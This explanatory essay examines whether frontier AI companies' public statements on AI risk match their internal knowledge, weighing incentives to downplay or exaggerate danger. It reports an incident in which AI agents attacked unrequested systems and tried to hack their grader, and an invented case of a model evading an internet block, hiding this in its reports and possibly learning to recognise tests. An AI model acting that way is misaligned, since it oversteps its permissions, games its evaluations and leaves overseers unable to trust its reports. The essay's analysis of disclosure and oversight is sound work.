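# Corporate incentives to dismiss AI risk, and whether companies' public statements match what they know

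## The companies, their public positions and how a risk statement is made

AI risk is the possibility of harm from AI systems, ranging from injuries to people who use them today to catastrophes that kill many people or leave humans unable to control them. Much of what the public knows about it comes from frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies test their models before outsiders can use them, hold the records of what went wrong, and decide how much to publish. Their suppliers and investors also comment on AI risk. The most vocal is Nvidia, which makes the chips that much of the industry uses.

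All of these companies have money at stake in what people believe about AI risk. By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, as Stan reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026). Fear of AI could bring the companies stricter laws, lawsuits and wary customers, though a reputation for building something powerful enough to fear might also attract investors. The central question is whether a company's public account of a risk matches its internal assessment, meaning what its staff believe and what its private documents contain about that risk. A company plays down a risk when it describes the risk as smaller, more distant or less certain than its own evidence suggests. A motive to play down a risk doesn't prove that a company has done so, and a claim that serves its interests can still be true.

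### Present harms, misuse and loss of control

Present harms are already happening to people, such as when a program ranks job applicants unfairly or a chatbot encourages a distressed user to hurt himself. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, such as by breaking into a hospital's computers or making a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend and they cannot correct or stop it.

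The risks have different causes and remedies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that misuse depends on the safeguards developers put around a model and how they test them. He says loss of control depends on how carefully they train the model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Some dangers fall outside all three groups. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), also lists serious economic disruption, and Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned of a few organisations gathering too much of AI's power.

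Because these dangers are separate, a company can admit one and deny another, so readers learn very little from being told that a company admits AI is dangerous. A company can also talk about one danger so much that people overlook another. Critics made a similar complaint about a March 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which called for a six-month pause in training the largest models and gathered over 30,000 signatures. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts other researchers' objection that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and passed over harm the industry was already doing.

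People often sort the dangers into "near term" and "long term" instead. Bristow and colleagues think both labels mislead, since bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future and loss of control may do significant harm within a decade. An incident in 2026 supports the second point. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Amodei calls this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet, though someone could accept all the facts in his account and still reject that forecast.

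### Four explanations for the same reassuring sentence

If an executive tells a reporter that loss of control is very unlikely, the statement might reflect honest disagreement, a sincere but self-serving belief, selective silence or a knowing misstatement. Each of these would leave different evidence.

Honest disagreement is common in this field. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the dispute between researchers on present harms and researchers on catastrophe to one estimate, the chance that people will be able to build autonomous agents they cannot control. Researchers on catastrophe generally expect this to happen eventually, while researchers on present harms put the chance in the foreseeable future at negligible or nil. Many sceptics have no commercial stake in the question. If the executive's doubt is honest, her private messages will match her public remarks, people without a stake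 will share her reasons, and she will be able to name a result that would change her mind. She should also hold the same view if she changes employer.

A sincere but self-serving belief is harder to detect. The executive means what she says, but her interests helped her believe it. People tend to check unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence, and a company may promote those who share its outlook. Her emails match her interviews here too, so a search for an incriminating memo finds nothing. One sign of such a belief is an uneven standard of evidence, where the company repeats an alarming test three times before anyone accepts it but never repeats a reassuring one. Other signs are opinions that change when financial interests change, and views that vary by employer across many people. Self-interest can also shape the beliefs of someone who warns of danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should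 Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but observes that he is asking everyone to slow down while running the company that is winning the race.

Selective silence means publishing only true statements while leaving out something important. Evidence of it comes from comparing the tests a company ran with the tests it reported, or an early draft with the final one. A company may have good reasons to leave out a result, because it is unconfirmed or because its details may help an attacker. One omission therefore proves little, and it matters more whether the omitted items all point to the same conclusion.

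A knowing misstatement requires the most proof. The speaker must have had contrary evidence and understood it before making the statement. A colleague's memo raising the concern is not enough, because one department of a large company may not know what another has found. The record has to show when the finding reached the speaker. The risk researcher Seth Baum uses the term "politicized skepticism" for doubt voiced for some purpose other than understanding the question better. Such doubt can become knowing misstatement, although the person voicing it may half believe it.

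Comparing a company's public and private statements exposes silence and misstatement, but not self-serving belief. If a company has persuaded itself that AI poses little danger, the two will match even if it is wrong.

### From a test result to a public sentence

Selective silence does not need anyone to order it. An invented case shows how it can come about.

A research team gives a new model 1,000 routine programming tasks and blocks its access to the internet. In 40 runs the model gets around the block, and in 12 of those it doesn't mention this in its final report to the user. The team writes a memo with the counts, the transcripts and a guess that training taught the model to put finishing a task ahead of obeying the limits on how to do it. The researchers have already shaped the result by choosing which behaviour to look for, how many runs to pay for and how realistic to make the tasks,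 and no one writes a memo about a danger that nobody tests for.

The memo goes to the managers who decide on release. They can, for example, fund a larger test, delay the release, or order the fault fixed. Suppose they order more training, and the count falls from 40 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000. The researchers warn that they cannot tell whether the training removed the fault or taught the model to recognise the test. The managers can then pass on both figures and the researchers' warning, or only the lower figure.

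Company lawyers read the draft as an opponent in court might. Someone suing the company could use an admission that it knew of a fault it did not understand, or a promise that the model is safe. Lawyers therefore have reason to cut both alarming and reassuring sentences, but they can also insist on disclosures that the law requires. In this case they cut the guess about the cause as speculation, along with the doubt about the extra training.

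The communications staff choose the title, the order and the verbs. They change "got round the block and did not report it" to "in rare cases exceeded its permissions". Their editing can help people outside the field understand a technical text. It can also draw more attention to the finding, since a model that "escapes" will get more coverage than a model with a fault rate of 0.6 percent.

Policy staff, who deal with governments, consider how legislators will use the document. They may add a recommendation, move a passage to the front because it supports a rule the company wants, or delay the document until after a vote.

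The company then publishes the finding, perhaps in a risk report (a document in which an AI company sets out how dangerous it judges its own models to be), a blog post or a brief mention in an interview. Before publishing a document, the company may redact it by removing passages. Redaction might be justified for a full description of how the model got around the block. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Amodei refers his readers to, is a redacted version.

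In the invented case, the company's public statement reads, "In testing before release, the model exceeded its permissions in fewer than 1 percent of runs, and we have since strengthened our safeguards." If the safeguards are real, the sentence is true. It omits the original figure of 40, the 12 incomplete reports and the researchers' doubt, although nobody involved in producing it lied. An investigator with the drafts could distinguish this history from one in which the researchers had found 6 cases at the start and understood them completely, but an investigator with only the published sentence could not.

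Real companies will vary the order or merge some of the steps, and a chief executive can skip them all by posting on X. In September 2026, Amodei proposed, among other things, that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. This bears directly on the early stages, because an evaluator with that access could see the 40 as well as the 6.

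### Public positions in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the leaders of the industry disagreed openly about the size of the danger and about one another's motives.

Anthropic warns about AI risk most insistently of the companies, but it limits what it claims and asks for. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei set out to map the risks of powerful AI while rejecting "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. By November he wanted legislation to slow frontier AI development, though he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

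OpenAI's leaders have moved close to him on loss of control. In *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they do not say where the first limit should lie or who would check that companies respect it. The statement therefore commits OpenAI to less than its tone suggests.

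In July, Google DeepMind cofounder Demis Hassabis asked for an American-led standards body to vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). He wanted it modelled on FINRA, the organisation that polices US stockbrokers. By October he was stressing the balance between regulation and opportunity, in remarks reported in The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026).

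Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at the White House on September 29 about layers of auditing and the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The occasion was a voluntary accord between President Trump and six AI firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", while Amodei welcomed it because it advocates steps similar to his own plan for embedded evaluators.

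Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, had already written in November 2025 that he wanted a "humanist superintelligence" that stays within limits and serves people, rather than an unbounded, highly autonomous system. Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the risk of losing control of AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a category error, because software is not alive and has no motives. He did accept the risk of misuse, agreeing that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things.

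Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the warnings most bluntly. In September 2026 he told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, and said the executives predicting catastrophe "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, 2026). He suspects them of seeking relief from existing laws. Days later he said the track record of AI "doomers" was "literally horrible" (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026).

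Huang's position is less absolute than those lines suggest. He calls concerns about AI safety legitimate and wants companies to spend engineering effort on them. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, thinks his position has hardened, because a few weeks before the CBS interview he had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. The two remarks are consistent, since a company could lose control of a product without ending the world by 2030. Huang's estimate of zero is harder to defend. He objects that the 10 to 20 percent chance of societal collapse given by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has no basis in research, and Hinton himself calls such figures a "wild guess". But if there is too little evidence to support Hinton's estimate, Huang's has the same problem.

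## Why a company might play danger down

A company has an obvious reason to play down a danger if admitting it would cost money. Economists have also found less obvious reasons, some of which affect even honest people. These reasons apply more to some AI risks than to others. A company can expect to pay in full if its chatbot injures one user, but the damages from a catastrophe could be so large that the company would never pay most of them.

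### Harm that a company cannot pay for

A company that causes an accident can lose no more than it owns. Lawyers call someone who can't pay what a court orders "judgment proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects behaviour. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because the victims can't collect more. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility can lose only its $100 million.

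Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion is about to release a model with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1,000 billion in harm. The expected cost to society (the chance multiplied by the harm) is $1 billion. The company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected cost is only $100 million, and other people bear the remaining $900 million. If the release would earn the company $400 million and bring no other benefit, the company would gain $300 million on average while society as a whole lost $600 million.

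The company also has too little reason to take precautions. In Shavell's model, society does best with the amount of care x that minimises x + p(x)ℓ, where p(x) is the chance of an accident given that much care and ℓ is the loss if one happens. A risk-neutral company with assets y, smaller than ℓ, minimises x + p(x)y instead. Suppose a safeguard costing $80 million would halve the chance of the catastrophe. It would save society $500 million in expected harm but the company only $50 million, so the company wouldn't buy it.

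This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company must pay for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care, and Shavell finds that the problem is then less severe. If a court would accept the $80 million safeguard as proper care, the safeguard is worth buying because it would remove the company's whole expected liability of $100 million. But negligence rules may give a company another reason to play the danger down, because a court will be slower to demand an expensive safeguard if the industry has persuaded everybody that the danger is remote.

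If the company bought insurance, the insurer would have a strong reason to find out how dangerous the model is. But full cover at a fair price would cost the company in this example $1 billion, $900 million of which would pay for losses it would never otherwise bear. Shavell shows that a company in this position will buy no cover if it is not averse to risk. A more cautious company will also buy none if its assets are below a certain level.

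Shavell's theory is about what companies do rather than what they say, but it shows that a company and the public could know the same facts and still want different things. A company that wants to make a release the public would refuse has a reason to keep the public from learning the odds of harm. This motive should be strongest for catastrophes, because the damages could exceed what the company is worth, whereas a company worth $100 billion would pay a $50 million verdict for an injured user in full.

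The theory works less well for the worst catastrophes, because executives have lives and families to lose, and limited liability doesn't protect those. It's hard to believe that an executive who took human extinction seriously would accept the risk merely because nobody would be left to sue. She would have less personal reason to be cautious about a disaster that mostly killed strangers.

### The price of regulation

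Companies may also play down danger to avoid new rules. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, surveys objections to warnings about AI and suggests why developers might raise them. He thinks developers fear that any first concession will lead to extra safety work, lost ground to competitors, or even a ban on further research. He compares them to the tobacco and oil companies that denied the harm their products did.

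Denying a danger is also risky, because the truth may come out. Suppose a company expects a profit of $10 billion and regulation would cost it $3 billion. The chance of regulation is 40 percent if it admits a danger and 20 percent if it falsely denies it. If the false denial is exposed, the company loses $5 billion in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Its expected profit is $8.8 billion if it admits the danger, and $9.4 billion minus $5 billion times the chance of exposure if it denies it. Denial is therefore more profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 12 percent.

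The company could also say nothing. Suppose silence leads to regulation 25 percent of the time, and the company would lose only $1 billion if people learned what it had withheld. If q is the chance that the truth comes out, the choices compare as follows.

| Choice | Chance of regulation | Cost if the truth comes out | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the danger | 40% | none | $8.8 billion |
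| Say nothing | 25% | $1 billion | $9.25 billion − q × $1 billion |
| Deny the danger | 20% | $5 billion | $9.4 billion − q × $5 billion |

On these figures, denial is a company's best choice only if the chance of exposure is below 3.75 percent. Silence is best between 3.75 and 45 percent, and admission is best above that. The figures are invented, but silence is best over a much wider range than denial, so an investigator should probably expect to find more omissions than lies.

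The 12 percent threshold between denial and admission also depends on how much a denial lowers the chance of regulation and how soon exposure would come. If a denial lowered the chance of regulation only from 40 to 37 percent, it would save the company money on average only if the chance of exposure was below 1.8 percent. If exposure would come ten years later, and the company discounts future losses by 10 percent a year, the $5 billion penalty counts as about $1.9 billion today and the threshold rises to 31 percent. An executive who expects to have left by then may not count the penalty at all.

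A company that wants to mislead also has more room to do so with forecasts than with test results. If it misreports how often a model failed a test, a single leaked spreadsheet can prove it. A forecast that loss of control is very unlikely may take years to prove wrong, and even then the executive who made it can say she believed it. The example also assumes that regulation always hurts the company, although some companies may gain from rules that hurt their rivals more.

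### What outsiders should conclude from silence

Staying silent worked well in that example because lawmakers reacted mildly. Disclosure theory, a branch of economics, predicts that they would have been much more suspicious.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied how an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker, as when a salesman faces a buyer or a regulated firm faces a regulator. The party can withhold facts but can't state false ones. Milgrom proved that if the decision-maker can detect withholding, they will assume that anything missing is bad, so the party's best response is to disclose everything that matters. The economist Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument at about the same time.

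Suppose ten companies have each tested a model for a dangerous ability, and their scores run from 1 (harmless) to 10 (very dangerous), with one company at each score. If all ten keep quiet, a regulator who knows about the tests will assume that each model scores about 5.5, so the company with a 1 would rather publish. Once it does, the average among the silent companies rises to 6, which gives the company with a 2 even more reason to publish. This continues until only the company with a 10 is still silent. It has nothing to gain by publishing, but the regulator can now infer its score.

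Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to look at only a few facts. The salesman shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The same reasoning could apply to a short risk report. If a company ran 50 comparable tests and reported 10, a suspicious reader should assume that the other 40 went no better than the worst of the 10.

But Milgrom points out that his main result depends on the buyer being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders usually can't verify that about a company. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would change only the share price and not the company's future earnings. In one, investors can't tell a manager who has no information from one who is hiding it. *Persuasion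 under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive. If the test goes badly, the seller can say nothing and look just like a seller whose test was inconclusive.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 100 companies each have a model, that half of the models have a serious hazard, and that 60 of the companies have tested for it. The 30 that find no hazard publish their results, and the other 70 companies stay silent. Of those 70, 30 found the hazard and 40 never tested, and about 20 of the untested models have it too. A silent company therefore has about a 71 percent chance of having the hazard, compared with 100 percent if every company had tested. If only 10 companies had tested, the figure would be 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent rate for all companies, so a regulator could infer almost nothing from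 silence.

A company with bad results therefore benefits if outsiders believe tests are rare or inconclusive, and a company that fears bad results may prefer not to test at all. A regulator could require each company to list the tests it ran, even if some results stay private. Missing results would then look suspicious again. Evaluators with the employee-like access that Amodei proposes could check that the list was complete.

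Even a complete list would leave some innocent explanations for silence. A finding about how to misuse a model may be too dangerous to publish. Disclosure might also bring lawsuits or help competitors. Dye calls this kind of information "proprietary", meaning that releasing it could change the company's earnings. A company might hold back even fairly good news if publishing it would cost more than it gained.

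People are also less suspicious of silence than Milgrom's theory predicts. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory game in which one player, the sender, had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another, the receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Unlike buyers of a bad phone, people who trust a company's silence about loss of control may not get that feedback until it is too late to be useful.

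### Beliefs that suit the people who hold them

A company may also play down a danger without realizing it. Its staff may have persuaded themselves that the danger is small, in which case their public reassurances are sincere.

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models how a group of otherwise sensible people could explain away bad news. Colleagues on a joint project all receive the same bad news about the project. Each of them can accept it and stop, or explain it away and carry on. Accepting it is unpleasant because people feel hope or dread about the future, while denying it leads them to make bad decisions. The model leaves out private information, so nobody in it is copying a colleague who might know better.

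Denial is more likely to spread through a group when it makes the other members' prospects worse. If optimistic traders at a bank keep buying bad mortgages, the truth becomes more frightening for anyone whose job and savings depend on the bank, which makes it more tempting to ignore. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. Denial is less likely to spread in a team that keeps trying in a match it will probably lose, because the players' optimism does their teammates little harm and makes the bad news easier to face.

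He also gives a condition for when the same group could settle into either shared realism or shared denial:

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

Here q is the initial chance of good news, θH is the project's value after good news, θL is its value after bad news, and 1 − α measures how much each person's outcome depends on colleagues. The value θL has to be negative, so continuing after bad news does damage. If the condition holds, both outcomes are possible for some range of how much people care about feeling hopeful. For example, if the project is worth 1 after good news and −2 after bad news, and the chance of good news is 80 percent, the condition holds when more than 30 percent of each person's outcome depends on colleagues. Two companies with similar staff and identical evidence could therefore reach opposite views of the same danger.

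In a hierarchy, subordinates tend to adopt the leader's beliefs, because the leader's mistakes affect them more than their own mistakes affect the leader. Bénabou expects collective denial most often in organisations working on new, complex technology that is usually profitable but carries a small chance of disaster. He also expects it where people can't easily leave, perhaps because their savings and reputations depend on the organisation.

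Frontier AI companies fit the first description closely but the second less well, since their researchers can often find work elsewhere. But researchers who leave may give up valuable shares, and a job at a rival doesn't protect them from a danger that threatens the whole world. Bénabou makes a similar point about global warming, which no individual can escape by changing employer.

The best evidence he cites comes from the financial crisis of 2008. Cheng and colleagues found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They were also slower to sell as prices fell. People who secretly expected a crash would be unlikely to do this with their own money. Foote and colleagues found that banks kept many of these securities. The banks' analysts understood quite well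 what would happen if house prices fell, but they thought a fall was very unlikely. An AI company could make the same kind of mistake if it correctly described how a system might escape control but based its estimate of the probability partly on hope.

Bénabou's evidence about individuals is stronger than his evidence about companies. In an experiment by Mayraz, people assigned to be buyers or sellers predicted different future prices depending on whether they would profit from a high or a low price, even though they were paid for accuracy. When Bénabou wrote, nobody had formally studied this kind of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, so he relied on case studies and official inquiries. His model shows that denial could spread through an AI company, but not that it has. The same model could also apply to a company whose staff have a stake in believing that AI is very powerful.

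Bénabou concludes from the model that organisations have reason to set up protections for whistleblowers and other dissenters before bad news arrives. This is because once it arrives, everyone in a group may want to silence the person who brought it, including people who would earlier have agreed that dissent was valuable.

### A reputation shared with the whole field

A company can suffer for what other companies do, which Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called a "reputation commons" problem. If the public can't tell careful firms from careless ones, one firm's accident damages them all, much as one farmer's overgrazing damages a shared pasture. Anthropic has warned investors that another developer's accident could hurt it in this way. This tie between one person's or company's standing and that of AI as a whole is called reputational association. It also gives AI researchers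 a reason to care about what anybody says about AI, even if their own work is harmless.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum, 2018) makes the fullest case that corporate incentives could distort the debate. It begins with early AI researchers, whose grand predictions failed. In 1973 the Lighthill report led the British Science Research Council to sharply cut its support for AI. Enthusiasm recovered, then collapsed again in the late 1980s. Researchers call these downturns "AI winters". Many who stayed in the field turned to narrower problems and became wary of anyone who talked about machines smarter than people, since more hype could bring another winter.

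These researchers had an honest reason to doubt superintelligence, because the problem had turned out to be much harder than their predecessors expected. They also had a political reason, because talk of superintelligence threatened their funding, either by raising hopes that would be disappointed or by causing fear that would lead to regulation. They could guard against both by saying that superintelligence was impossible or very far away. Baum thought that some academics were already doing this, though he considered it less likely during a boom, when researchers could defend AI by pointing to real achievements.

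Yampolskiy calls one version of this objection "Keep it Quiet". Its supporters argue that public discussion of AI risk could cost researchers their grants, invite regulation or bring on another AI winter. He also reports that some senior researchers raised concerns about how a paper on deliberately malicious AI might affect future funding. This is better evidence than a guess about motives, since the researchers brought up money themselves. But it is one anecdote from a writer on the other side of the debate, and the researchers may also have thought the paper was wrong.

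Baum was more worried that corporations might later copy the tobacco industry's strategy of insisting that the science was unsettled and that regulation should therefore wait. Several large companies were already working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across many subjects, and they could afford a campaign as large as any that tobacco or oil companies had run. He also cited a survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs, who mostly held liberal views but tended to oppose government regulation.

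He thought such a campaign could work even better for AI than it had for tobacco. The people who understand AI best are often those building it, and he compared relying on their expertise to asking tobacco growers to study cancer. Many AI academics already doubted that superintelligence was possible, so a company could quote sceptics it had never paid. Those sceptics would also be hard to prove wrong, because the technology didn't exist. And companies such as Facebook and Google could influence what the public read.

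Baum was describing what might happen, and he found little of it in 2018. Most of the scepticism he examined looked like honest debate. Sceptics weren't buying advertisements, and they mostly weren't attacking the researchers who disagreed with them. He noted that Mark Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt, then leaders of Facebook and Google's parent company, had expressed doubts about the danger, and that one observer suspected Zuckerberg of wanting software to seem "always friendly and tame". Baum treated this suspicion as possibly just conjecture.

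*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found that only 2 of 45 AGI projects had dismissed concerns about risk. Corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety, the opposite of what one would expect if profit alone made people dismissive. A 2020 update covering 72 projects found a similar divide, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

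The survey can't show whether companies believed what they published. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) cautions that it relied on public information and may have missed some projects. Most corporate projects didn't list profit among their goals, although many were presumably seeking it. A project's staff could also worry about safety while its parent company denied the danger. Baum gave the example of ExxonMobil, whose scientists confirmed climate change while the company publicly cast doubt on it.

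### What has happened since 2018

Baum advised people to watch whether AGI became profitable, since companies would then have more to protect. The incentive to play down danger is much stronger now that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. Outside shareholders could also push for reassuring statements, pressure that founders with firm control, like those at Facebook and Google in 2018, might have resisted.

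The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind warn of danger, contrary to what the tobacco comparison would suggest. The strongest denials come from Huang and Andreessen. All of them profit from AI, so a financial stake alone can't explain why some warn and others reassure.

Baum recognized that companies might also express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment, or might praise their own safety while casting doubt on their rivals'. These possibilities are sensible, but they make his theory hard to test. If denial and concern can both be political, neither shows whether the speaker is sincere. To judge that, an observer needs to know what the company believes in private or see what it does when safety is expensive.

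His explanation for academic scepticism is somewhat easier to test. If fear of another AI winter caused it, the scepticism should have weakened as money poured into the field. Some prominent researchers, including Hinton, do now warn of catastrophe. However, AI became far more capable over the same years, which would have changed the minds of honest sceptics too. Comparing researchers who saw the same progress but depended on different sources of money would be more informative.

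The danger is also less hypothetical than it was in 2018, because there are now cases to examine as well as theories. People can still disagree about whether the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident shows that a catastrophe is likely, but it is harder for a company to claim that nothing can be known.

### Why a motive cannot refute an argument

Yampolskiy's survey includes an argument by Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook. LeCun wrote that people want resources and influence because evolution gave them those desires, and that engineers have no reason to build the same desires into machines. Facebook had an interest in the public believing this, but whether it is true depends on how machines come to pursue their goals, not on who employs LeCun. Yampolskiy answers with research suggesting that such drives can arise as a means to other goals. This is the right kind of reply because it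 applies no matter who makes the argument.

A speaker's motive matters more when people have to take his word for something. Suppose a listener thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. An independent evaluator would call it safe 90 percent of the time if it were safe and 10 percent of the time if it were dangerous, so her reassurance should raise the listener's confidence that it is safe to 90 percent. A company spokesman might call it safe 95 percent of the time if it were safe and 80 percent of the time if it were dangerous, so his reassurance should raise that confidence only to about 54 percent. The listener learns very little from the spokesman, but has no reason to take his reassurance as a sign that the model is dangerous.

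Yampolskiy sometimes leaves too little room for honest disagreement. He argues that a clever person who studies the best work on AI risk will find it hard to stay unconvinced, and he recommends education as the cure for denial. Yet informed researchers with no commercial stake still disagree. In a later survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also treat the sceptics' arguments as mistakes, but they are more careful about motives. They write that they can't "in good faith" say whether any particular sceptic has a hidden agenda, and they suggest that readers consider the motives of people on both sides.

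## Why a company might exaggerate danger

Many critics think AI companies have a motive to exaggerate danger rather than dismiss it, because frightening people about AI can be good for business. These critics include academics who want tighter control of technology companies and a Trump adviser who wants less regulation. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics say that talk of human extinction makes a company's technology sound powerful, attracts investors and recruits, encourages rules that smaller rivals can't afford, and draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

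### Danger as an advertisement

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who cofounded Google's Brain research team, has made this argument for years. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch, he accuses a few entrepreneurs of using the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors. If a technology could destroy the world, he jokes, "it has to be worth a lot!" He also says fear is a cheap way to get people talking about a company, which can then present its own product as the safe one.

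James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that predictions of godlike machines justify "astronomical valuations" for companies that have yet to show they can support themselves. An investor who believes a company is building humanity's last invention may stop asking about profits. Executives who warn of extinction also make themselves seem indispensable, as the only people responsible enough to build the technology they fear. O'Sullivan calls Anthropic's emphasis on safety "elaborate safety theatre".

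The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, similarly argued in 2025 that warnings about extinction portray flawed systems as all-powerful, which encourages more people to adopt them and feeds the idea of an arms race with China. This part of the argument is less convincing now because the systems are much more capable. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could complete software tasks of at least 16 hours.

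Competitors also accuse each other of exaggerating danger. In April 2026 Altman said Anthropic was using "fear-based marketing" to promote Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared this to building a bomb and then selling people a $100 million shelter. He conceded that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. Altman was criticising a rival's product, and O'Sullivan accuses him of the same tactic.

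Ng describes how people who exaggerate danger could come to believe what they say. He has seen people make mild statements about danger, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. He thinks some of them then continue because they want to stay consistent with their earlier statements. An executive who acquired her fears this way would hold a sincere but self-serving belief, so her private emails wouldn't contradict her public statements.

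It is much harder to show that the advertising works. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in August while it was warning loudly, so the warnings didn't drive customers away. But Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that demand for its coding tools explains at least part of the growth. The investor Gavin Baker complains that Amodei's warnings have hurt the industry by turning the public against AI and encouraging opposition to data centres. Amodei replies that the public distrusts AI companies mainly because they haven't delivered the benefits they promised.

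### Rules that rivals cannot afford

In regulatory capture, an industry shapes rules to serve itself, for example by shutting out smaller competitors. Ng warned the US Senate about this in late 2023 in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*. He said that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. This gave them an interest, he argued, in "hyping up fear" to win licensing or reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them.

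In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). LeCun had earlier accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, in a post quoted by Futurism. In January 2026, LeCun still argued that regulating research and development would create "regulatory capture by big tech", according to the CFA Institute (2026).

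The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. Suppose a rule requires testing and audits that cost $50 million a year. A company with $65 billion in revenue would spend less than 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend half. The large company might welcome the rule even if the rule did nothing for safety.

Amodei rejected this view of regulation in an August 2026 post, which he wrote after Baker criticised him on a podcast that Sacks cohosts. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. In the example, an exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue would spare the start-up, but a challenger with $600 million would still have to spend over 8 percent of its revenue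 to comply. The exemption therefore prevents the crudest form of capture, but the rule may still protect the leaders from their closest competitors.

Kahn thinks Sacks offers a false choice. Large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. Large AI companies may also need less help from regulators than the theory assumes. The AI Now Institute, citing a 2021 article by its cofounder Meredith Whittaker, argues that the industry's reliance on ever more data and computing power entrenched the few companies that already controlled both. Amodei agrees that the cost of computing tends to concentrate economic power.

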